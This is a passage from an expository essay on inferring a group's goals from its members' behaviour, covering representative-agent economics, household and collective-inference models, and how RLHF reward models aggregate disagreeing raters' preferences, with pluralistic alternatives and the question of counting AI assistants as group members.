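This is the utility function of the representative consumer, so in this case the population does shop as if it were maximising an unweighted sum. But its shopping can't show that the weights ought to be equal. Taking $100 from Nora and giving it to Owen leaves total purchases unchanged, so they contain no evidence about whether the transfer is good or bad for the group.

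Cherchye and colleagues describe the conditions for this kind of aggregation as very demanding. Muellbauer (1976), in *Community Preferences and the Representative Consumer*, allows curved Engel curves and some differences in taste by giving the representative consumer an income that depends on how income is distributed and need not equal the average. An observer then has to know something about the members' incomes, so this approach only partly avoids studying the members.

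A group can also have a different kind of preference from all its members. Suppose Nora values a dollar a year from now at 90 cents and Owen values it at 50 cents, and each discounts every further year at the same rate. On average, they value a dollar at 70 cents if it comes in one year and 53 cents if it comes in two. If they act on the average, they prefer $100 now to $135 in a year, which is worth $94.50. But they prefer $135 in two years, worth $71.55, to $100 in one year, worth $70. Nora would wait in both cases and Owen in neither, but the pair seems to give in to temptation when the $100 is available immediately. Someone who applied Evans and colleagues' model of temptation to the pair's choices would infer that the pair is prone to temptation, although neither person is.

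Jackson and Yariv prove in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* that a population can have a representative with the same kind of preferences as its members only if the members' utility functions are linear in what they receive. Anything that varies between people, such as their discount rate or aversion to risk, can enter these functions only as a separate added term.

A group of consistent shoppers can even contradict itself. In this example, Nora and Owen each have $30 to spend every month.

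| | Prices | Nora buys | Owen buys | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Rice $2, pasta $1 | 15 rice | 9 rice, 12 pasta | 24 rice, 12 pasta |
| April | Rice $1, pasta $2 | 12 rice, 9 pasta | 15 pasta | 12 rice, 24 pasta |

Nora's choices are consistent. In April she could have bought her March basket for $15 but chose something else, and in March her April basket would have cost $33, which she couldn't afford. Owen's choices are consistent too, with the months reversed. But the pair's April basket would have cost only $48 of their $60 in March, and their March basket would have cost $48 in April. Each month they turned down a cheaper basket that they chose in the other month, which no single consumer would do if they had stable preferences and preferred more food to less.

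In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that this problem is general. If there are at least as many consumers as goods, each consumer's rationality puts almost no limits on how the market's total demand responds to prices. Demand must respond continuously, depend only on relative prices and respect the overall budget, but otherwise nearly any pattern is possible. Casella, Thoron and Trannoy (2007) report in *Alan Kirman* that Kirman and Koch extended the result in 1986 to people with identical preferences and different endowments, as long as their preferences are not homothetic. Preferences are homothetic if a person with twice the income buys twice as much of everything.

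Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, attacked macroeconomists' common practice of assuming a representative agent anyway. He argued that the assumption, which economists often defended as a convenience, is unjustified and usually leads to misleading conclusions. He thought it especially unsuitable for studying unemployment, which he saw as a failure of coordination. A single agent can't fail to coordinate with itself, just as a single tenant can't have Nora and Owen's problem with the kitchen. Nobody trades in many of these models, although trade is a large part of an economy. He concluded that economists should abandon the representative agent.

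An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, simulated an economy of varied agents who have limited access to credit and insurance and can't freely divide up their working time. They then asked what preferences a single household would need to produce the same aggregate employment, consumption and wages. Its utility function would have to be unstable or non-concave, as economists often find when they fit a single household to American data. So if a nation's preferences seem to keep shifting, the cause may be the attempt to describe many households as one.

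These results show that a group's members can be rational without the group having a single goal, so an observer needs some other reason to infer one from its behaviour. Some groups may still have a goal. A company with a purchasing department, for example, has a procedure for making its purchases consistent, which a market lacks. In the cases where the inference works, the members' goals are nearly the same, the group has a fixed boundary that separates what it perceives and does from everything else, or the observer already knows how the members interact.

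### When the observer knows how members interact

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the economist Pierre-André Chiappori developed a model of households that gives each partner their own preferences instead of treating the couple as one consumer. The model assumes that the couple always reaches an efficient (Pareto-optimal) arrangement. They therefore act as if they were maximising a weighted sum of their utilities, but the weights can change with their wages and other circumstances.

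In the simplest version, Owen and Nora each care only about their own spending and free time. Any efficient arrangement then works as if they first divided the income they don't earn from work and then each chose their own working hours. An observer can use this to learn how they divide that income. Suppose that a $1 rise in Owen's hourly wage reduces Nora's hours by exactly as much as an extra $20 a week from investments does. Owen's wage can affect her hours only by changing her share, so both changes must raise her share by the same amount. Owen's hours similarly show how Nora's wage affects his share. From both sets of responses, the observer can work out how their shares depend on wages and investment income and recover each person's preferences, up to a constant that reflects how much each was getting to begin with.

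An observer can learn a lot about two people from their household's behaviour this way, but the method still requires information about each member, because the observer has to see each person's hours separately. It also depends on assumptions about how the members interact. The kitchen example breaks two of these assumptions, because the outcome is inefficient and Nora's cleaning affects Owen directly. The method also doesn't show whether the couple shares its money fairly, because that requires comparing the two people.

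Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues assume even more about the interaction in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents follow a central controller that tries to maximise a weighted sum of the agents' rewards. The observer can't see the controller, but infers the agents' rewards from their behaviour and uses these to reconstruct the controller's goal. In one example, the agents are traffic signals at four junctions, and the two near a highway may deserve more weight.

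Natarajan and colleagues first tested the method on agents moving towards the centre of a 5 × 5 grid, and it correctly gave the centre the highest value. Traffic signals were harder. In the five traffic situations they list, the expert always took one particular action, and the learned policy gave that action a probability of between 0.30 and 0.43. They consider this a reasonable imitation and report that the learner sometimes did better than the expert. However well it imitates the expert, the method can't show that a group has a goal, because it assumes that a controller is maximising the sum.

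### When members nearly agree

If all the members want roughly the same thing, the differences between them may matter less. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, consider a system that learns by watching many people, whom they call teachers. Each situation and action has certain features, such as the time it takes, and a teacher's reward is a weighted sum of the features. The teachers share an underlying set of weights w*, but each acts on a slightly different version

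w<sub>i</sub> = w* + η<sub>i</sub>

where η<sub>i</sub> is random variation. The aim is to find a policy that does well by w*, even though no teacher may be acting on exactly those weights.

Noothigattu and colleagues show that some standard algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning do fairly well when given everyone's behaviour at once. These algorithms look for a policy that produces each feature about as often as the teachers did on average. Since reward is a weighted sum of features, this policy gets about as much reward under the shared weights as copying a randomly chosen teacher would. The expected loss compared with the best policy is at most proportional to the number of features times the typical size of the variation in the teachers' weights.

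The full version of the paper tests this with 50 simulated teachers who cross a room to fetch a bottle of milk. The room is a 10 × 10 grid with 16 babies, five of them crying. Walking past a crying baby soothes it, and walking past any other baby disturbs it. The shared weights are 1 for making progress, 0.5 for soothing a baby and −0.5 for disturbing one. The learned policy earned almost exactly as much as a random teacher, which was 3.93 when the variation had a standard deviation of 0.5 and 0.39 when it was 1. So teachers have to be quite similar to count as "like-minded", at least for this task.

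Even unlimited data can leave the best policy unknown. Suppose the teachers choose between three cafés. A is decent on both price and food, B is cheap with bad food, and C has excellent food but is expensive. If the shared goal gives price and food equal weight, A is best, but some teachers will put too much weight on price and others on food, and the teachers may split evenly between the three cafés. A different shared goal, concerned with noise and distance, could make B the best café and produce the same split. Noothigattu and colleagues use a case like this to show that no algorithm can always do better than copying a random teacher.

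For a single repeated choice, researchers developed an algorithm that looks for shared weights that would produce the observed split between the options, assuming that the variation follows a bell curve. They tested it on 500 simulated teachers choosing between three options, and repeated the test 1,000 times. Over a wide range of settings, it found the best option every time, even when the most popular option was nearly always the wrong one. A group's best option can therefore be one that few of its members choose, and an observer can sometimes discover this from their choices alone.

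This depends on treating differences between members as errors. Noothigattu and colleagues defend the assumption with an analogy from John Rawls, who compared morality to grammar. People may share the same moral rules but apply them imperfectly, as fluent speakers make slips when tired or distracted. That may be true of some moral judgements, but it is less plausible for conflicts of interest. If the errors average out to zero, the shared goal is the average of the members' goals. Ana's and Ben's utilities average 5 for X, 5.5 for Y and 5 for Z, so both could be described as supporters of Y who make mistakes. But the average would be the same if they really wanted opposite things.

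### A group-level model that depends on timing

Active inference, the theory Kulveit hopes to build on, has led some researchers to claim that a group of agents who reason by Bayesian inference must itself be a Bayesian agent. Heins, Klein and colleagues (2022) test this claim in *Spin glass systems as collective active inference*, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model has the same form as a spin glass, a model physicists use for magnets.

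One can think of the members as people who keep voting yes (+1) or no (−1). Each sees how their neighbours last voted and treats those votes as evidence about the right answer. If Δ is the number of neighbours voting yes minus the number voting no, a member votes yes with probability

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(ζ + γΔ)))

The number ζ represents the member's initial leaning and γ their trust in the neighbours. If the members update their votes one at a time, the group's behaviour has an exact description of its own. Each pattern of votes s has an energy

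E(s) = −γ Σ s<sub>i</sub>s<sub>j</sub> − ζ Σ s<sub>i</sub>

where the first sum covers all pairs of neighbours. In the long run, the probability of a pattern is proportional to exp(−E), so the group spends most of its time in low-energy patterns. With a positive γ, these are patterns in which neighbours agree. If we treat log probability as utility, as Lee and colleagues do, the group wants agreement. Heins and colleagues also show that if some members' votes stay fixed, the remaining votes follow the probabilities that Bayesian inference would give, with the fixed votes as evidence.

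But the energy function changes if everybody votes at the same time. Suppose the group is Nora and Owen, with γ = 0.5 and no initial leaning. Each has a 73% chance of matching the other's last vote. They agree 73% of the time if they take turns, but only 50% of the time if they vote simultaneously, because each is then trying to match a vote that the other may be about to change. Heins and colleagues' formula for simultaneous voting gives all four patterns the same energy in this case. So the pair appears to want agreement when they take turns and to be indifferent when they vote simultaneously, although neither person's beliefs or way of choosing has changed.

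The result also requires trust to be mutual. If Nora tends to copy Owen while he tends to do the opposite of what she does, they will cycle through the same four patterns, and the energy formula no longer applies. Heins and colleagues expect such asymmetries to be common in real groups. They add that even when the result holds, the group is not an active inference agent, because it forms estimates but doesn't use them to choose actions. This conflicts with the claim that systems of agents are agents at every level.

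### Fitting one agent to a voting group

In *As One and Many*, Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025) simulate a group that repeatedly chooses between three slot machines, which produce the outcome that members normally prefer with probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. One member observes the result and passes it on. Then 4, 8, 16 or 100 others each choose a machine, and a final member turns their choices into the group's choice. This arrangement gives the group a fixed boundary, so there is no doubt about what it has perceived or done. The members already know the odds, so they have nothing to learn.

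The researchers then fitted a single-agent model to the group's choices. They estimated one number, α, which measures consistency much like β in the Boltzmann model. They first checked that the method could recover a known α. It could for values between 0 and 1, but at higher values the choices were almost deterministic and the estimates became unreliable. They therefore kept the members' α below 1 in their four experiments.

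| What the researchers changed | Estimated α of the group |
|---|---|
| Nothing (identical members) | Same as the members' |
| Members had different values of α | Rose with the members' average, but more slowly |
| The group always chose the machine with the most votes | Much higher than the members' average |
| Members preferred different outcomes | Much lower |

In every experiment except the one with majority voting, the group chose each machine with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Suppose that each of 100 members has a 50% chance of choosing the best machine and a 25% chance of choosing each of the others. A group that chooses in proportion to the votes also picks the best machine half the time, but one that always chooses the machine with the most votes picks it more than 99% of the time, because the members' errors mostly cancel. An observer who didn't know the voting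 rule might think that each member chose this reliably.

The experiment with different preferences shows a more serious problem for inferring goals. Suppose half the members want the usual outcome and always choose the first machine, while the other half want the opposite outcome and split evenly between the other two. If the group chooses each machine in proportion to the number of members who choose it, it chooses them 50%, 25% and 25% of the time, exactly like a group whose members all want the usual outcome but choose carelessly. Since Waade and colleagues estimated only α, disagreement could show up only as inconsistency. But even an observer with a more flexible model couldn't distinguish the two groups, because they behave identically.

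Waade and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to decide which models to consider, and that a group may not have a suitable model of its environment. Their method could apply to real groups with clear boundaries, but such boundaries may be hard to find. For example, if a sales manager offers an unauthorised discount, it's not obvious whether this is the company's action or something its environment did to it.

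### A school of fish as one agent

Golden shiners are small fish that prefer dim water. A single fish can't tell which way the water gets darker, but a school can follow a moving patch of shade. In a model that Berdahl and colleagues published in 2013, each fish swims more slowly where it is darker and otherwise only stays near its neighbours and lines up with them. The fish on the darker side slow down and the others turn towards them, so the whole school turns towards the dark.

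Heins (2026), in *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference*, uses a simulation of this kind to ask whether one can describe the school as a single agent with beliefs. If two fish swim at different speeds, the difference is evidence about how the light changes along the line between them. Fish in other positions provide evidence about other directions. Heins combines this evidence into a probability distribution for the direction in which darkness increases, and treats that distribution as the school's belief. The school's next heading should then be a compromise between that direction and its current heading.

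Heins simulated schools of 4 to 256 fish, running each size 64 times. One measure of accuracy is the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions, which is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for one at right angles. At the centre of the school, the cosine was 0.97 for 64 fish but 0.54 for 256, because a large school covers water in which the light changes in different directions. When he shuffled the speeds among nearby fish, accuracy fell to almost zero, so the estimate depends on which fish are slow. The beliefs he attributes to larger schools are overconfident. With 128 fish, the average ratio of squared error to the variance the belief implied was 2.98 instead of 1.

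The school's movements matched the predicted headings better than chance, though less well for larger schools. A formula based on those headings accounted for about 90% of the variation across school sizes in time spent in dark water. Heins notes that he used the same simulations to choose the model's settings, so the fit to new data may be worse. He hasn't so far identified anything in the school that stores the belief from one moment to the next. An observer can calculate the belief from the fish, but it is still a hypothesis that the school's own movements carry out the same calculation.

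This is still better evidence of agency than a lectern provides, because the account predicts where the school will go and could turn out to be wrong. But it is mostly evidence about what the school detects. Heins assumes that the school prefers darkness, rather than inferring this from its behaviour, and shows that under certain conditions an agent with that preference would steer roughly as his model predicts. The assumption is reasonable because real shiners prefer dim water, but that is a fact about individual fish. The swimming alone couldn't rule out that the school wants light and is systematically wrong about where to find it.

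## What reward models learn when people disagree

Reinforcement learning from human feedback also fits a single goal to the behaviour of many people. Developers pool raters' choices between pairs of answers and train one reward model on them. The reward model's input doesn't include who made each choice, so an answer gets the same reward whoever is judging it. When raters disagree, training therefore combines their preferences by some aggregation rule.

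Developers usually fit the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts that a rater will choose answer a over answer b with probability

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

where r is the reward. Two answers with equal rewards should split the raters evenly, and an answer whose reward is 1 higher should win 73% of the time. This is the Boltzmann model for two options, with β set to 1. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.

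That makes sense if the raters all want the same thing and sometimes make mistakes. If they want different things, the result is what Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the utility function of a "mythical user". This user is the single person whose preferences would best explain the choices many people made.

### The voting rule behind the fit

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted rewards aggregate preferences by Borda count, which here means ranking options by their average chance of winning a comparison. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to give any option any reward.

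Suppose an option wins 75% of its comparisons but the current rewards predict only 60%. Raising its reward would make the raters' choices more likely, so these rewards can't be the best fit. At the best fit, each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. The predicted average rises with the option's reward, so ranking options by reward gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

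Suppose 51 of 100 raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 49 rank them B, C, A. A is the first choice of a majority and beats each of the others by 51 to 49. But B wins 49% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, because everybody prefers B to C. The average win rates are 51% for A, 74.5% for B and 24.5% for C, and B gets the highest reward. The best-fitting rewards are about 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C.

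| Comparison | Raters choosing the first answer | Predicted by the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 51% | 33% |
| A or C | 51% | 69% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The fit gets each answer's average right but every pair wrong. Someone who looked only at the fitted rewards would think two thirds of the raters prefer B to A, when slightly more than half prefer A.

What the group appears to want also depends on which comparisons the developers collect, and how often. If they dropped C, A would get the highest reward. If they kept C, A would get the highest reward only if raters compared A with B more than 24.5 times as often as they compared each of the other pairs.

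Raters who understood this could exploit it. If the 51 who favour A claimed to prefer C to B, the average win rates would be 51% for A, 50% for C and 49% for B, so A would get the highest reward.

### What the choices leave out

B may still be a good answer. It is everyone's first or second choice, whereas A is the last choice of 49 people. Whether B is better than A on average depends on how much people care, which their rankings don't show. Suppose the 51 raters value A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and the other 49 value them at 0, 10 and 5. B then has an average utility of 9.49 and A only 5.1. But the utilities could instead be 10, 1 and 0 for the 51 and 8, 10 and 9 for the 49, which would give A an average of 9.02 and B 5.41. If raters always choose the answer they prefer, both populations produce the same data.

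Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility, even with unlimited comparisons. They also show that the fitted ranking does match it, under mild conditions, if people's utilities for an option differ from its average only by independent random noise with the same distribution for every option. People with different interests rarely differ in this way.

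Their example is a hypothetical chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. If most of the students rating its answers have high incomes, they will prefer answers that don't discuss the Pell Grant, an American subsidy for low-income students. Leaving it out saves most users a moment's reading but deprives a poorer student of something much more valuable. The Borda count largely fails to reflect this difference because it depends only on where an answer stands in each person's ranking, not on how much more that person values it than the next answer.

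In a test with artificial data, Siththaranjan and colleagues gave each option a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 had a utility equal to their number. Options from 0.8 up had a utility of either twice their number or zero, with equal probability, so they still had the highest average utilities. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda count instead of these averages. By that count, the options from 0.8 up rank about level with an option with a utility of 0.4.

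Underweighting extreme preferences isn't always a fault. A method that followed average utility could let a few people who have, or claim to have, very intense preferences decide how a chatbot behaves. But developers who simply fit a reward model have chosen one aggregation rule over another without discussing the choice.

### When everybody's preference loses

The Borda count respects unanimity. If every rater prefers B to C, it ranks B above C, because B has the higher average win rate. A reward model that has to generalise to new answers can't always match the Borda count, so it may rank C above B even when every rater prefers B.

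*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models that score an answer by taking a weighted sum of its features. It assumes that raters judge answers in the same way but with different weights. Using a weighted sum is somewhat realistic, because one can view a reward model as a network that computes features, followed by a final layer that takes their weighted sum.

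In a simplified version of their construction, answers vary in detail and warmth. Two thirds of the raters value both equally, while the rest dislike detail and don't care about warmth.

| | Detail | Warmth | Value to the larger group | Value to the smaller group | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each pair, two thirds of the raters choose the more detailed answer. The best-fitting reward is about 0.47 per unit of detail and nothing for warmth. Suppose we add a near-copy of each answer with 0.01 less detail, and the copy of C also has 0.02 more warmth. Both groups prefer this copy to C, because the extra warmth outweighs the lost detail for the larger group and the smaller group prefers less detail. The new comparisons hardly change the fit, which still gives warmth almost no weight, so the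 copy gets a lower reward than C.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain such failures by comparing the model's weights to a budget. Large weights imply confident predictions, which fit badly when raters disagree, so disagreement keeps the weights small. Fitting the model then puts this limited weight on features that distinguish answers in many comparisons or by large amounts. A tiny difference between two similar answers has little influence, even if everyone agrees about it.

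Ge and colleagues prove that no standard convex measure of error prevents this when rewards are linear. The same methods can also fail to return the majority's ranking, even when the majority's preferences contain no cycles and a linear reward could represent the ranking exactly. A linear rule that uses only the majority's preference in each pair can fix this second failure, but any such rule will sometimes override a unanimous preference.

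Ge and colleagues also give a rule that avoids both failures. It scores each answer by how many others it beats in a majority vote. It then fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the highest-scoring answer that some linear reward could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. This works if each rater's own ranking fits a linear reward. They present the rule as a theoretical result and don't claim that it outperforms existing training methods.

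A more flexible reward model doesn't guarantee a solution. Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimous preferences can still lose when rewards are polynomials of any fixed degree, or come from a small neural network with one hidden layer and a limit on the size of its parameters. The counterexample for polynomials grows more elaborate with the degree, from 8 answers at degree 2 to 112 at degree 10. The proofs don't cover the much larger networks that developers train, and they don't show how often such failures happen.

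Changing the data can help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the differences between the compared answers are all the same size and point evenly in every direction. Developers could try to approximate this condition by choosing or reweighting comparisons, but even when it holds exactly, the fitted reward can still contradict the majority's ranking.

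Unanimity may matter more when the "voters" are principles, as in the proposal for a vote among ethical principles, than when they are people. A large group of people is hardly ever unanimous about a comparison, but principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness will often favor the same answer. A reward model that breaks the unanimity rule could then prefer an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another.

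Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, ask how far a reward must depart from linearity to satisfy unanimous and majority preferences. Suppose three answers have a single feature, with values of 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them in increasing or decreasing order but can't put the middle one first. If X, Y and Z lay on a line like this, no linear reward could rank the compromise Y first. Nasipuri and colleagues let each answer's reward depart from the linear formula and look for the smallest total departure that satisfies the majority and unanimity conditions. When majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops some of the preferences in it.

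These corrections apply only to answers in the training data, so the reward for new answers has to remain linear. A second version of the method therefore penalises the linear part for the comparisons it gets wrong. This version reduced violations of unanimous and majority preferences by 16.12% compared with a linear Bradley–Terry model, on a dataset of deliberations that records each annotator's choices. This is evidence from real raters that the usual fit contradicts them more often than it has to, although most of the violations remain.

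### How much average utility the group can lose

Gölz and colleagues use a different measure of the loss, called distortion. It is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that training could have achieved to the average utility it did achieve. A distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half the average utility they might have had.

They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that people choose between answers according to a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities and a shared β. Because choices are then noisy, a person with a slight preference will sometimes choose the other answer, so the frequency of choices gives some information about the strength of the preference. Without noise, the Borda count can have infinite distortion.

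Even when choices are noisy, comparisons don't always reveal which answer has the highest average utility. Suppose β is 5, so someone choosing between answers with utilities of 1 and 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. About 20% of users give one special answer a utility of 1 and all the others 0. The remaining 80% give the special answer 0 and all the others 0.1. The few strong preferences and many weak ones balance, so every comparison splits 50–50. The special answer has an average utility of about 0.20 and the others 0.08, but if there are many answers and each user compares only one pair, no method can do better than guess which answer is special.

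From cases like this, Gölz and colleagues derive a minimum distortion for any method that gets one comparison per user, when there are many possible answers:

(β / 2) × (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−β</sup>)

The minimum distortion is about 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.53 when β is 5. With several comparisons per user, this minimum still applies to any method that rarely picks an answer that loses to every other by majority vote. The Borda count's distortion is at most the square of the minimum, or about 6.4 when β is 5. Another training method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the minimum. It looks for a maximal lottery over answers, within the limits developers set on how far training can change the model.

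The difference between the methods grows when developers require the trained model to stay close to the original one, as they usually do. Suppose that β is again 5 and a chatbot can give a full answer, a short answer or a poem. For 97% of users, these have utilities of 1, 0.2 and 0, respectively. For the other 3%, the poem has a utility of 1 and both answers have a utility of 0. The original model almost never gives full answers, and training can't change it enough to make them common. But raters nearly always compare the short answer or the poem with a full answer. The poem wins 3.6% of these comparisons, mostly because of the 3% of users who value only the poem, and the short answer wins 3.2%.

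The poem gets a higher reward than the short answer if comparisons with the full answer are at least 110 times as common as direct comparisons between the poem and the short answer. The chatbot then learns to write poems, which have an average utility of 0.03, although it could have given short answers, which have an average utility of 0.19. Nash learning would favour the short answer, because users choose it over the poem 71% of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that in such cases the distortion of ordinary training can grow exponentially with β. The distortion has no upper limit if developers can pair answers however they like.

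They point out that public leaderboards have a similar weakness. Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes between anonymous answers, also fits a single Bradley–Terry model, so the top-ranked language model might serve the average user considerably worse than one ranked below it.

These results are worst cases, and they assume a common scale, with everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and the same β for everyone. They show that even someone who accepts this assumption can't count on a reward model to maximise average utility.

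### Methods that keep the disagreement

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to fitting one reward to everybody. They would treat the 100 raters differently.

| Method | What the 100 raters would get | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | B | Comparisons of every pair equally often |
| Nash learning | A, which beats both others | The majority's margin for each pair |
| Avoiding answers that some people strongly dislike | B, which nobody ranks last | A decision about how cautious to be |
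| Proportional choice between first choices | A 51% of the time, B 49% | Permission to choose at random |
| A separate policy for each group | A for the 51, B for the 49 | Knowledge of who is in which group |

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy is a reward model that estimates a range of utilities for each answer instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset in which half the comparisons came from raters judging helpfulness and half from raters judging harmlessness, without giving the model labels to distinguish the two. They measured how much of the variation in utility the answers explained. In one version of the method, this was 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. Developers could take such a drop as a warning that they had mixed different standards.

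The range can also guide training. On prompts designed to get chatbots to misbehave, a standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred a harmful answer to a safe one 25.1% of the time. A model that estimated ranges did so 32.1% of the time when it scored answers by their average utility, and 13.4% of the time when it scored them by a value near the bottom of the range. With the second method, its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

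This works without anyone recording which standard each rater used, which helps when developers don't know why raters disagree. But scoring answers by their worst plausible utility is also a rule for combining preferences, similar to the worst-off rule. Scoring this way suits a choice between a useful answer and a dangerous one. For the Pell Grant, it would help only if the poorer students' loss showed up near the bottom of the range. The method also estimates each answer's range separately, so its estimates don't show whether the same people dislike different answers, and a minority could lose every time without being noticed.

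Protecting particular groups requires knowing who belongs to them. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a model that can treat users differently according to their groups. Developers list the groups in advance, and the groups may overlap, so someone might be both a parent and over 60. Each group has its own preferred distribution over answers, and a user gets a weighted mixture of the distributions for all their groups. After a user makes a comparison, the method updates the distributions and weights of all that user's groups. The aim is that no group would do much better if all its members got some other fixed mixture.

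They tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings as utilities to simulate one comparison per person. For each of six overlapping groups, including one that contained everybody, they compared the group's average utility with what its best fixed mixture of coffees would have given it.

| Method | Average distortion for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| A policy that depends on the user's groups | 1.08 |
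| Serving the four coffees at random | 1.12 |
| Nash learning for everybody together | 1.28 |

Nash learning made people better off on average than a randomly chosen coffee did, but it made several groups worse off. This is good evidence that a method can raise the average while failing particular groups. The losses were far smaller than the theoretical worst case. In the main test, simulated drinkers always chose the coffee they had rated higher, and the distortion bound is infinite in that case. However, the researchers chose the groups by judgement after seeing some of the data, and choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among the answers a chatbot can give. A second test showed a similar advantage, 1.07 against 1.36, but its ratings came from a language model playing different people.

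The method assumes that the groups are the right ones, so a minority that nobody listed gets no protection of its own. Brodkey and colleagues also compare each group's outcome with the best it could have had, which differs from helping the group with the lowest utility. A group that dislikes all four coffees could have a distortion of 1 and still have low utility.

Proportional rules don't need a list of groups, because they give people influence in proportion to their numbers. Hollender and Kraiczy mention a 2025 proposal for proportional alignment by Kim and colleagues. The simplest version is to pick a rater at random and follow their first choice, which is the linear pooling that Fay and Gus could have used for their holiday. Unlike Nash learning, this sometimes gives the 49 raters their first choice, but it gives them their last choice 51% of the time, even though everyone could have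 had their first or second choice every time. Proportionality is more attractive across many separate decisions, where people who lose one can win another.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) sort people into clusters and learn a separate goal for each cluster, without requiring a list of groups. They assume that members of a society nearly agree on what values such as safety and comfort mean, but disagree on how much each one matters. Each person's goal is then a weighted sum of the same few values, and people in a cluster share the same weights.

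To learn these, the method asks people which of two behaviours better serves a particular value, such as safety, and which they prefer overall. It assigns each person to the cluster that best predicts their preferences, updates the meanings of the values and the clusters' weights, and repeats. It also trains a policy for each cluster and asks people about the policies' behaviour, so that the questions cover situations that matter in practice. Using more clusters makes it easier to fit everyone, so the scoring also rewards differences between clusters.

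One test involved 15 simulated firefighters with five ways of weighing professional procedure against saving lives at any cost. In ten runs, the method found four clusters eight times and five clusters twice. On new comparisons, a firefighter's cluster predicted their preferences 96.8% of the time on average, compared with 92.2% for an existing method. In a driving task with 28 simulated people and 14 sets of weights, the method found between four and six clusters and predicted 90.8% of preferences, compared with 89.0%. It learned the meaning of comfort less well than that of achievement or safety, matching people's judgements of comfort 74.8% of the time.

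The simulated people all meant the same things by their values and used weighted sums, so these tests can't show whether real people do. For example, two people may both value safety, but one means fewer accidents and the other means less police surveillance. The clusters can also be hard to tell apart. In the firefighter test, the two most similar clusters disagreed on only about 5% of comparisons, and sometimes two clusters with different preferences led to the same behaviour.

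Keeping clusters can show who disagrees and about which values, but a fire brigade that needs one set of procedures still has to combine the clusters. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes learning weights for individual agents and combining different people's values as separate steps.

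## Groups that include AI systems

An AI system that has learned people's preferences may later work alongside them, as the assistant does with Ana and Ben. Adding up the group members' utilities ranks X first if the assistant counts as a member and Y first if it doesn't.

### Members, copies and procedures

Anyone who counts the assistant as a member of the group has to decide how to count copies of it. Suppose Ben also gets an assistant, which learns from him to value X at 0, Y at 4 and Z at 8.

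| Who counts | X | Y | Z | Highest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 10 | 11 | 10 | Y |
| Ana, Ben and Ana's assistant | 18 | 16 | 10 | X |
| Ana, Ben and one assistant each | 18 | 20 | 18 | Y |
| The same, with a second copy of Ben's assistant | 18 | 24 | 26 | Z |

Ana and Ben can each change the group's goal by running another copy of their assistant, even though neither of them wants anything new. Two people who both want Z would each count, but Ben can't quickly create another person to win a vote. One remedy is to give each person a fixed share of the weight, half for them and half for all their assistants combined. With only Ana's assistant present, the sums are 9, 10.5 and 10, however many copies she runs.

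Another view is that the assistant's goal is only a copy of Ana's, so its utilities are evidence about hers and add nothing to the sum. The assistant has learned her preferences slightly wrong and values Y a little more than she does, relative to X and Z. A thousand copies of the assistant would be no better as evidence than one, because they would all make the same mistake.

The assistant could also be part of the group's decision procedure. Suppose Ana votes for X, Ben votes for Z, and they let the assistant break the tie. If it picks X, the group gets X. An observer who wants to predict the group's choices needs to know that the assistant breaks ties, just as they need to know how a court combines its judges' votes. But this role doesn't mean a trustee should care what the assistant wants.

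For an assistant trained to represent one person, treating its goal as a copy of that person's seems the best default, since otherwise people could gain influence by running more assistants. This works less well if training goes wrong. If a training error made Ana's assistant prefer Z, its goal would no longer be a copy of hers. A trustee could reasonably treat that as a fault to repair, unless there were reason to think the assistant's own interests mattered. An observer would still have to take the preference into account, because it would affect what the group did.

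### A score for misalignment in mixed groups

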